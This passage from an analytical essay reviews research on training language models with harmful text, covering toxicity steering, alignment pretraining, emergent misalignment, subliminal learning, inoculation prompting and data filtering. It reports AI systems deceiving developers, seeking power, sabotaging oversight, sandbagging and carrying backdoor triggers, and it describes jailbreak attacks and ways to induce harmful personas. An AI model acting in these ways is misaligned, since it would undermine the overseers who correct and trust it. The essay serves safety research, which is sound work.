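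Li and colleagues tested the idea on a tiny network that had to fit twelve artificial features into four dimensions. When one group of features was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high. As they added more examples of that group, its entanglement fell towards the average for the other features, about 0.8.

For the Olmo models, they instead measured how well simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the activations, which is related to entanglement but not the same. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the one trained only on C4. The model trained on 4chan text also had more components from which a classifier could detect toxicity very accurately. This difference is more useful because steering adjusts the best of these components.

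They then asked each model to continue prompts from Toxigen and used Perspective to score the continuations from 0 to 100, where higher is more toxic. They also measured language-modelling loss, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Some models received no treatment, while others received an instruction to be respectful, steering at one of three strengths, or one of two kinds of post-training. These were supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example conversations, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to train it to prefer the better one.

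| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
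| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained on clean data, so the intuition behind filtering is right about base models. Every treatment reversed the order. Weak steering reduced the 4chan model's toxicity by 33 points and the clean model's by only 5. After DPO, the 4chan model was 11 points less toxic than the clean one. After supervised fine-tuning, the gap was less than 2 points, so the benefit of including 4chan data depends heavily on which treatment developers apply after pretraining.

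Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity in the 4chan model but damaged it badly. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that the probability it gave the correct next token fell, on a geometric average, to 54% of its previous value. In the clean model, the same setting reduced it to 76%. This result is in tension with the entanglement hypothesis, which implies less collateral damage in the model that had learned toxicity more distinctly. One possible reason is that the same setting moves activations further in the 4chan model. It is fairer to compare the models at similar losses, where the 4chan model was still less toxic. With medium steering, it had a toxicity score of 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model with strong steering scored 19.8 at a loss of 2.88.

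With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10% 4chan text and rose at higher shares, though it stayed below the level of the steered clean model. With DPO, a 15% share did best on Toxigen, by a narrow margin. Li and colleagues warn that developers would have to find the right share for their own models by experiment.

They also attacked the models with an automated method that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model. With strong steering, those rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. Training on 4chan data gave no protection by itself but a modest advantage when combined with strong steering.

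Li and colleagues found that detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan text grew, whereas Longpre and colleagues found that even their strictest filter lowered Toxigen scores by less than a point. Their testing methods may explain the difference. Longpre and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on labelled examples of the task, while Li and colleagues only showed theirs four examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning may supply much of what filtering removed, at least for the kinds of hostility that the examples cover. This gives some support for keeping hateful text out of the main model's training data and using it to train a separate monitor.

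These models are also very small by current standards. On a general knowledge test where guessing would score 25%, they scored between 31% and 33%. A model that weak may need thousands of forum posts to form a clear representation of toxicity, while a much larger one might form it from the hostile remarks that any filter would miss. The advantage of adding toxic text could therefore shrink with scale, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

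### Documents about how AI systems behave

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied a different kind of harmful text, the large amount of writing on the internet about AI systems that lie, seize power or resist being switched off. A language model told to act as an AI assistant might use this writing to predict what an AI would do, and then do it, for example by deceiving its developers or seeking power. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

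They tested the idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on data with most discussion of AI filtered out, which meant replacing 9.3% of the main training data. They trained two others on unfiltered data plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set, an AI in a high-stakes situation chose the misaligned action, and in the other it chose the aligned one. The documents' formats included research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction.

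The researchers then gave each model questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources. Another 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks, had no matching documents.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
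|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Unfiltered, misaligned examples throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Unfiltered, misaligned examples in the last tenth or so | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% |
| Unfiltered, aligned examples throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Filtered, aligned examples throughout | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% |

The last column gives results after all the models had received the same post-training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

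Filtering reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 31%, and the difference was larger on the textbook questions. Adding good examples to unfiltered data reduced misaligned answers to 9%. The model with both did slightly better than the model with good examples alone, so a developer can combine the two methods, although the small extra gain from filtering may not justify the effort.

Tice and colleagues observe that many of the good documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and then rejects it. The filtered model had seen almost nothing about AI systems in such situations and was probably ignorant of the considerations involved. This fits the argument for awareness well, because the best results came from text that includes the bad option along with its refusal. But the experiment did not test whether the refusals mattered or whether any description of a well-behaved AI would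 have been enough. Testing that would require another model, trained on good examples in which the AI never considers the bad option.

The content of the examples did matter. In a separate comparison, Tice and colleagues added long fictional stories with kind and loyal AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. These worked much less well than the documents about specific high-stakes choices. This may be because most of the text in the stories is plot and scenery, or because the targeted documents resemble the test questions, which would make the main result look stronger than it is. The drop from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions counts against simple memorisation, but those questions came from the same method and cover similar dangers.

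The unfiltered model's figure of 45% is also hard to interpret, because a model that guessed would give the misaligned answer half the time. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to pick an answer by its position. Because the researchers presented every question in both orders, that tendency pushes the result towards 50%. Some of the model's apparent misalignment may therefore come from guessing or position bias. The rise to 51% with misaligned examples throughout training is equally hard to interpret. Adding those examples only near the end of training had a much clearer effect, with misaligned answers at 67%.

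The model that had read misaligned examples throughout pretraining was the worst of the four main models before post-training, but afterwards it gave misaligned answers 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model and 28% for the filtered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to target in post-training, as Li and colleagues found with toxicity. That would be striking support for awareness, because these documents showed the AI choosing badly and offered no correction.

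The evidence for this explanation is thin. When the same kind of documents appeared only late in pretraining, 42% to 43% of answers were still misaligned after post-training, which is worse than with no added documents, so any benefit must depend on timing. The researchers were able to do only one training run for each condition, so chance may have played a part. They also report that the same model's misalignment fell early in the last stage of pretraining, while it was still being trained on misaligned examples, and they could not explain why. Even after the reversal, it gave more than twice as many misaligned answers as the model trained on good examples.

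Adding the good examples lowered average scores on seven general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Adding them only at the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer could add such documents to an existing base model without repeating pretraining from the start.

### Where filtering seems to work better

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these approaches. It keeps much of the harmful material but rewrites it with context that explains the harm, adds examples of refusals, and marks unsafe passages with a tag, as in labelled training. Tice and colleagues cite it alongside Li and colleagues as evidence that some exposure to toxic content leads to safer models. Because *Safety Pretraining* changes several things at once, it is better evidence for the combination of methods than for any one of them.

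The main counterexample is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. The resulting models lacked the dangerous knowledge and resisted later attempts to train it back in, so in this case ignorance worked as a safeguard.

The difference probably lies in what a model must learn in order to refuse. It can recognise a request for help with a biological weapon without having learned any of the procedure, but it needs some idea of what supremacists argue to reliably recognise a disguised supremacist argument. Technical instructions are also easier to remove, because they appear in a limited number of specialised documents and are difficult to work out from everything else, whereas contempt for a racial group turns up in novels, court records, family letters and news reports. In the terms of the fairness literature,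 the rest of the data redundantly encode the contempt, and do so far less for the laboratory procedure.

Whether to filter out a text doesn't depend only on whether it is technical or moral. Tice and colleagues suggest filtering out detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because these could help a model work out when someone is watching. They propose combining more good examples, added context for existing discussions of misbehaviour, and selective removal of the most harmful material.

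### Toxicity and AI stories as stand-ins

None of these experiments removed or added text specifically for its harmful moral views. Most used toxicity scores, which an automated classifier assigns largely by tone. One such classifier, Perspective, was trained on comments from online forums, where hostile people tend to be rude. An essay arguing in measured, academic prose that one race should not vote may contain no insults, threats or obscenity, so it could easily score as non-toxic. Books, on the other hand, scored as the most toxic category in one of Longpre and colleagues' datasets, because novels contain swearing and sex.

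This affects every method. A filter would leave the calm essay in the training data. Labelled training would put the "good" marker in front of its sentences, teaching the model to imitate them. Steering away from toxicity might only make a supremacist answer more polite. The measurements would also fail to detect the problem, because Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the data and to score the models' output, and Korbak and colleagues used a single classifier for labelling and testing. A model that had learned to defend supremacism courteously would count as a success. Even a better classifier of tone would not catch everything, since models can also pick up traits from training data that looks entirely harmless.

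The 4chan experiment comes closer, because many posts on that board express a racist outlook as well as using racist words. But Li and colleagues measured only how toxic the models' writing was and how well the models could detect toxicity. They did not test whether a model trained on the board's posts could identify a polite racist argument, or whether it would treat job applicants differently by race.

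Stories about AI are another kind of stand-in for text with harmful moral views. Tice and colleagues used questions about conduct rather than tone, which better test what a model would do. But a document about an AI describes the character that the model will later play, while a supremacist pamphlet describes a human author's views. A model might learn from the pamphlet how supremacists think without concluding anything about how an AI assistant should behave. Removing the pamphlet might then do little to improve the assistant's conduct, and much of the benefit of good examples might depend on their being about an AI.

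In a direct experiment, researchers would sort training documents by the standpoint they defend, regardless of tone. They would train one model on data without the supremacist documents, a second on data that included them, and a third on data that paired each one with a label or a reasoned rejection. They would then ask all three models to identify supremacist essays that contain no slurs, and to decide cases in which race should make no difference. The sorting would be expensive and open to dispute, because people would have to agree on which documents defend supremacism and which only describe it.

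## Fine-tuning experiments on how harmful perspectives enter and are kept out

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for researchers to control what each example contains. Researchers can train a model on examples that express no harmful opinion and see whether it acquires one anyway, which would mean that perspectives have proxies, as race does. They can also test whether representing a perspective explicitly during training helps keep the model from adopting it, much as including the group column helps a bank repair its lending model.

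### Flawed code and hostile answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear with two comparison datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code presented as educational.

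Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong sets of answers. They asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models trained on any set of wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

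Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than absurd ones, so a check for blatant errors would miss some of the worst data. In datasets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code the share of bad examples had to reach 75%. Training a model to cheat on real coding problems did not make it broadly misaligned, though it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

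These answers were bad in themselves, but *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) produced the same effect with harmless data. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions about art, music and literature, with answers that expressed odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. They suggest that the model interpreted the strange answers as a sign of ill will.

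Flawed code and odd tastes seem to work as proxies in these datasets. The datasets contain no hostile sentences, so filtering for them would change nothing. A lending program learns from the bank's own files that a postcode predicts refusal, but nothing in the fine-tuning data connects bad code with malice. The model presumably learned that connection in pretraining. It also uses the connection to determine what kind of character should be giving its own answers, while the lending program uses postcodes to assess other people.

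### Harmless facts that add up to a person

In later work on what they called weird generalisation, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographical facts that were individually harmless but together matched Adolf Hitler, and the model took on his persona. Many people love Wagner's operas, but only Hitler fits a long enough list of such facts. This resembles Tschantz's proxy made up of several innocent features.

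A model can pick up a harmful perspective from data that doesn't describe a person. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reproduced a case in which researchers trained a model only to answer numbers with place names, such as 91 with "Danzig", the German name for Gdańsk. The data contained no nationalist text, but the model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, began to produce German nationalism and Nazi-era history without being asked for it.

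Models can also adopt a harmful persona without fine-tuning. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, put the harmless facts about Hitler into the prompt instead. Llama 3.3 70B began identifying as Hitler at about six facts. Its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92% to between 20% and 30% with 32 facts in the prompt. GPT-4.1 adopted the identity almost as readily, but its alignment score fell only to between 70% and 80%.

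Nobody changed the weights, so the facts must have elicited a persona that the models could already produce rather than given them a new outlook. That counts in favour of ignorance, since a model that had never read about Hitler could not infer him from a taste for Wagner. But to protect a model this way, a developer would have to remove a large part of twentieth-century history from the training data, and then do the same for the history around every other notorious figure. The difference between Llama and GPT-4.1 is more encouraging for awareness, because it shows that a model can adopt a persona's name without adopting all of its conduct.

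### Traits passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a stranger route, which they called subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then removed any explicit reference to the trait and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the remaining data, after which the student also preferred owls.

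Cloud and colleagues explain that when teacher and student start with the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output tends to move its weights toward the teacher's, and so toward the preference for owls. They found no transfer between models with independent starting weights.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested that condition on small open models, most with 160 million parameters. They trained many student models under different settings and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

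| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

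The gains are percentage-point increases in the probability that the student will name the animal. Transfer therefore does not strictly require a shared origin, but it is much weaker without one. Tests on larger models have found no transfer between model families. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student named cats 2.0% of the time before training and 1.2% after training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred cats. *Beyond Owls* (2026) showed that the skill of counting letters can pass between copies of one model through answers to unrelated questions, but a student from another family did not improve.

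Part of the signal is simply how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies and no other pattern. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo models. This finding comes closest to redundant encoding of those described here, because the frequencies carry the trait as postcodes carry race, and a filter that searches for owls will not find it.

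However, anyone with census data can interpret a postcode, while the numbers mean little except to a model closely related to the teacher. A developer can therefore avoid much of the risk by checking which model produced the data, and lending has no equivalent remedy. This check doesn't remove all the risk, since Tang and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose.

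Most of these experiments concern animals rather than morals, which limits their relevance here. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also points out that when the teacher favours the trait, researchers can't tell whether the student has acquired the preference or only the concept. For example, a student that mentions owls more often may not prefer them. With a moral perspective, researchers would similarly be unable to tell whether the student had adopted it or was only modelling it.

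### A toxic persona inside the model

If a model learns to connect bad code with bad character during pretraining, researchers might be able to find that character in its activations. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and many correspond to something a person can name.

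Wang and colleagues compared the average activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning on bad data, kept the 1,000 most promising candidates, and steered the model with each in turn. Ten features had the strongest control over misalignment. The most powerful of them responded mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. They limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.

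They propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them nasty. A nasty character is more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening it helps the model predict the fine-tuning data, but also brings out the character's other habits. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, which suggests that some models were playing a joker more than a villain.

The feature also gave early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while misalignment scores were still zero. It was also higher in the model trained to cheat at coding, which scored 0% on the main test. This audit uses awareness, and it works only because the model represents such characters distinctly enough for someone to find them. The case was easy, though, because the researchers already knew what the misbehaviour looked like and could compare the same model before and after brief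 training.

Good examples were enough to repair a misaligned model, without any explanation of what had gone wrong. Fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%.

Harmful perspectives look harder to keep out by ordinary means. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found a regular relationship between how often an unsafe persona appears in the subject a model was trained on and how often it appears in other subjects. Two standard ways of limiting how far training can change the weights barely altered this relationship. A developer who wants a model to learn the skill in a dataset without taking on the persona of its implied author needs a more specific method.

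### Steering towards the trait during training

Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, are one such method. Each vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it displays a trait, such as evil or sycophancy (flattering the user), and its average activations when it doesn't. Karvonen and Marks calculated their vectors for race and sex in much the same way. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic tried the method on open models including Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

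Researchers can use the vector to steer a finished model towards or away from the trait. They can also add it during fine-tuning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model then does not have to shift in that direction to fit the data.

Suppose a model is normally at 2 along the evil direction, and a flawed dataset is easiest to predict from 8. Ordinary fine-tuning will change the weights until the model reaches 8 on its own. If the researchers add 6 from outside during training, the model is already at 8, so the weights don't need to change to move it there. When the researchers stop adding the 6 after training, the model returns to 2. If they had added only 4, training would have changed the weights to make up the other 2, and the finished model would be at 4. Real training doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, because the data push the model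 in many directions at once.

Pope and Sydnor's repair of the lending model follows the same logic. If the bank leaves out the group column, the model attributes the effect of group to postcode, much as the weights take on a trait that a developer leaves unrepresented during fine-tuning. To prevent this, the designer in both cases supplies the unwanted factor during training and removes its influence afterwards.

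The method requires someone to know which trait to guard against. A vector for evil might do little to prevent polite contempt that lies in another direction. Anyone who has the vector can also add it to the finished model to induce the trait.

### Naming the bad behaviour in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting does something similar using the prompt. Tan and colleagues put a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait before each training example, then remove it after training. In their simplest test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained without the instruction learned both habits. When "You always speak in Spanish" preceded each example, the model learned to use capitals, though less reliably, and still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

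They then applied the method to emergent misalignment, using insecure code, answers that cheat on a task, and the odd tastes in music and art. In all three cases, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers after training. They argue that malicious answers are unsurprising from a model already told to be malicious, so the model learns little from them and its general character changes less.

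The instruction has to describe the behaviour. One that mentioned subtle errors in code worked, but a placebo with nearly the same wording and no mention of errors did not. Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on code that was insecure only when a secret trigger appeared in the user's message. Telling the model that it is evil when "an unusual token" appears prevented the trigger from working, even though the instruction did not name the trigger. Calling the model evil without mentioning a token was much less effective.

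In another experiment, they taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish, and then used instructions that relied on such associations as inoculations. These instructions worked only after the model had learned the associations. This bears directly on awareness, because a model can be inoculated only against something it can already recognise by name.

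In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) found that instructions that more strongly provoked the unwanted behaviour in the original model also tended to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 across four settings. However, three instructions that provoked a great deal of sycophancy did not inoculate very well, and one prompt that provoked no cheating inoculated well.

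Inoculation kept Tan and colleagues' models from developing a bad character after training on insecure code, but the models still wrote insecure code without the instruction.

### What brings the behaviour back

An inoculated model has learned to associate the bad behaviour with certain instructions, so similar instructions may bring it back. Tan and colleagues found several that did. They could not explain why telling a model "You write insecure code" produced broadly misaligned answers, when that sentence had not appeared in training and contained no malicious request.

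*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) later confirmed the problem, using an invented word for a quarantined setting in its inoculations. With no cue, the resulting model scored 0.21 for misalignment on familiar kinds of question and 0.17 on unfamiliar ones. Mentioning quarantine raised the scores to 0.51 and 0.37, and mentioning a simulation raised them to 0.43 and 0.33. Instructions that negated the inoculation often still brought out the behaviour. The behaviour depended more on the word than on its meaning, which makes it harder to argue that the model had understood what it was to avoid.

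*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts are most likely to revive a behaviour when they put the model into an internal state close to its state during inoculated training. Similarity between these states predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording did. The result is a correlation and covers two behaviours in one family of models.

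*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions to give bad advice often failed to elicit any, possibly because the original model refused. Instructions that don't elicit the behavior are less likely to inoculate well. Asking the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor" worked better. Safety training can therefore interfere with inoculation, a safety method that depends on the model misbehaving on request.

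*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the range of cues that trigger an unwanted trait by attaching the inoculation only to examples that show the trait. Clean examples get neutral instructions, unrelated statements or denials of the trait, so that training also includes cues that should not trigger it. This resembles labelled training and has a similar weakness, because anyone who finds the right cue may still be able to trigger the behaviour.

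### A filter that stopped working after exposure

So far, knowledge of a trait has mostly been an asset. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, supply evidence on the other side. Their method protects companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. It uses a reference model, normally the original, to estimate how much each training example would weaken the model's refusals:

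score(x) = g(x) · s

Training on example x moves the weights opposite to g(x), while moving them along s strengthens refusals. A high score therefore means that training on the example would make the model less likely to refuse. Hu and colleagues measure refusal by giving the model a harmful request and comparing how likely it is to start its answer with "I", as in "I cannot", and with "Sure".

In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on 1,000 harmless examples mixed with 100 openly harmful ones. The model then failed to refuse 98% of harmful requests. Filtering the training data with OpenAI's moderation filter reduced this to 75%, and filtering it with GradShield reduced it to 1%. In another experiment, the 100 harmful examples instead tried to change the assistant's identity and contained little that a moderation filter would flag. These raised the failure rate to 75%, which OpenAI's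 filter reduced to 29% and GradShield to 1%. Like the code and the recorder solos, the identity examples did harm that was hard to see from reading them.

Hu and colleagues then used reference models that had themselves been fine-tuned. A model fine-tuned only on harmless data still filtered reliably, but one fine-tuned on a mixture that included harmful data could no longer separate harmful examples from harmless ones. New models trained on the examples it selected became highly harmful.

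GradShield measures how training on an example would affect the reference model's own refusals. It doesn't have the model judge whether the example is harmful. A model that already answers "Sure" has few refusals left to weaken, so the compromised model might still have been able to tell good examples from bad if asked. It had also been trained to produce harmful answers, which is closer to adopting a perspective than to studying it. The result is a good reason not to use a model's own inclinations as a safeguard unless they are known to be sound, but it is much weaker evidence that knowledge of harmful views impairs judgement.

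### Ordinary data that passed moderation

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, looked for problems in ordinary data rather than planting harmful examples, as was done for GradShield. They fine-tuned several models on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of assistant dialogues. All 1,000 had passed OpenAI's content moderation for fine-tuning. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions that each had one misaligned answer. In one question, a user proposes to put all his savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer congratulates him.

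They also built a system that predicts such effects before training. A language model reads the dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly it pushes towards bad behaviour. A simple formula then combines these ratings with other information, such as how often each kind of misbehaviour usually emerges. The system scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leading models that read 100 examples and predicted the effects directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

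A classifier then used the forecasts to select which conversations to remove. The table shows the rise in misaligned answers after fine-tuning in percentage points, averaged over fifteen kinds of misbehaviour. Both edited datasets kept 756 conversations.

| Model | No filtering | Filtering guided by forecasts | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
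| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Fine-tuning on data that had passed moderation still added some misalignment. Guided filtering reduced it in all three models, but deleting conversations at random worked better on GPT-4.1. Chen and colleagues elsewhere treat a shift of about half a point as too small to affect behaviour, and only the improvement in Qwen3.5-4B clearly exceeds that. When another model held long test conversations with the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1, guided filtering was not clearly better than leaving the data unfiltered. Guided filtering helped more when there was more to remove. With 10% sycophantic business advice mixed in, it reduced the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

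A smaller test in the same paper is more relevant to awareness. Chen and colleagues hid examples of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, among harmless data. A classifier with a general instruction to find problems caught 2% of them. A more neutral instruction raised this to 9%, and describing the forecast misbehaviour raised it to 21%. Telling the classifier what to look for helped, although it still missed most of the examples.

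### How much depends on the manner of exposure

The clearest evidence that presentation matters comes from pairs of datasets with the same kind of bad content in different settings. Fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o hostile when the code appeared as an ordinary answer to a request for help, but not when the context was educational. Tan and colleagues got a similar contrast by adding one sentence to each example. They regard educational framing as a form of inoculation, and as with other forms, some prompts still bring out misaligned behaviour in the trained models. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) builds on this work and examines how the spread of a learned behaviour depends on the persona the training context evokes, relative to the model's default persona.

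The amount of bad data matters as well as its context, as the threshold for harm in Wang and colleagues' mixtures shows. Framing also requires someone to know that an example needs it, and no reader of the number lists would have thought to put a warning on them. An instruction that describes the trait may still help with such data, and Tan and colleagues report early signs that it reduces subliminal transfer, but a developer would have to suspect the trait first.

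Every large model in these experiments had already read a great deal of harmful text in pretraining, so the researchers varied how a model encountered such material again, but not whether it had encountered it before. Inoculation relies on that earlier knowledge, and so, it appears, does the process by which a model trained on a list of harmless facts adopts the persona of Hitler.

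## Where the analogy holds and where it fails

The pretraining and fine-tuning experiments test the fourth step of the argument without reference to lending, but none of them sorted text by the moral view it defended. Anyone who expects awareness to work for moral perspectives too therefore relies partly on the comparison with race and sex, so it matters how good that comparison is.

### What a sound analogy needs

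Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example. If swan A has the same colour as swan B, and B has the same colour as C, then A has the same colour as C. The same rule holds for the lengths of line segments. Swans of one colour also tend to gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that equal segments do, because the shared rule has nothing to do with why swans gather.

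In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test. The shared features must cause the result in the first case, and the second case must not be known to lack anything essential to that cause. Physicists once developed the theory of heat by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. The comparison failed Hesse's test when they found that the total heat can change, because a fixed total was central to the theory of fluids.

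Her test would also have rejected some good analogies. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, and proposed in 1749 that pointed metal, which attracted electricity, would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to the attraction, but he had good reason to try the experiment.

The philosopher Paul Bartha offered a looser version in 2010. It requires a clear connection between the shared features and the result in the first case, and some reason to think the same connection could hold in the second. A difference between the cases counts against the analogy only if it breaks that connection. John Norton objects that no general scheme can certify an analogy, because each one depends on particular facts about its subject. Bartha (2020) grants that there is no universal formal scheme. His two conditions are still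 useful as a checklist, as long as evidence settles each item.

A closer resemblance can even weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think simple life could exist on Mars. Ancient Mars was probably warmer than Mars is today, so it resembled Antarctica less. But cold is bad for life, so the case for life is stronger for ancient Mars. Similarly, some of the similarities between the fairness case and the language model case count against awareness.

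### The two features that do the work

Awareness works better than unawareness in the lending case for two reasons. Other data, such as postcodes, still reveal an applicant's group after the bank deletes that variable, and the bank needs the deleted variable to make its correction. The analogy holds only if both reasons have counterparts in the case of harmful moral views in AI, but it doesn't need counterparts for incidental details like money and postcodes.

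The deleted variable is not always needed. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) lists computational methods for identifying, without any demographic data, groups that a model may treat badly. The repaired hospital algorithm did not use race either, although the researchers needed records of race to find the fault and check the repair.

Harmful views seem to survive attempts to remove them from training data. Toxicity filters miss polite and coded versions, and models have assembled a Hitler persona from facts that no filter would remove. But a model recognises these traces only because of what it learned in pretraining, so the analogy holds only if no pretraining filter is thorough enough to remove that knowledge. A filter that thorough seems unlikely for racial contempt.

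The other feature transfers less well. Developers can teach good conduct directly, as OpenAI's researchers did when they repaired a misaligned model with examples of secure code. But bad conduct is harder to recognize without a description of it, since classifiers found hidden sandbagging much more often when their instructions described it. As with the hospital algorithm, developers can sometimes correct a fault in a language model without representing it, but will struggle to check for it unless they represent it.

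### What corresponds to the race column

A critic could say that the argument treats a harmful view, such as racial supremacism, as if it were a harmless fact about a person, such as race. Fairness researchers want to keep race in the records so that they can remove prejudice from decisions, and their findings give no reason to preserve the prejudice itself.

This objection suggests a better way to match up the two cases. A lender's files contain a race column, postcodes, and past approvals that loan officers' prejudice has distorted. Supremacist documents are more like the distorted approvals than the race column. Coded phrases correspond to postcodes, and a label recording which documents defend supremacism corresponds to the race column.

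When the cases are matched this way, filtering looks like removing prejudice from the data rather than like fairness through unawareness. A bank does this when it discards the old officers' decisions and trains on repayment instead, which solves the problem in the lending example. A developer who deletes supremacist documents is attempting the same thing. Unawareness is closer to keeping the documents and labeling none of them, as happens when a model trains on unfiltered web text. The fairness finding therefore supports labeling these documents more than it supports merely exposing a model to them.

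A defender of the original argument can answer that the bank has a clean substitute for its old decisions, while the developer has no second body of human writing that is free of contempt. The developer has to filter existing writing, and crude filtering removes a lot of text by and about minorities. Filtering it well requires a person or program that can recognise the contemptuous perspective. Chakraborty and colleagues similarly needed the protected attribute to decide which past cases to discard. This answer shows that whoever prepares the data must be aware of the perspective, but not that the finished model must be.

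### Knowledge that outlasts its purpose

A bank that has used race to fit its model can leave race out when it scores a new applicant. A language model cannot exclude what it has learned about supremacism in the same way, because that knowledge remains in its weights. The right prompt may elicit it, and anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune or steer the model towards supremacism.

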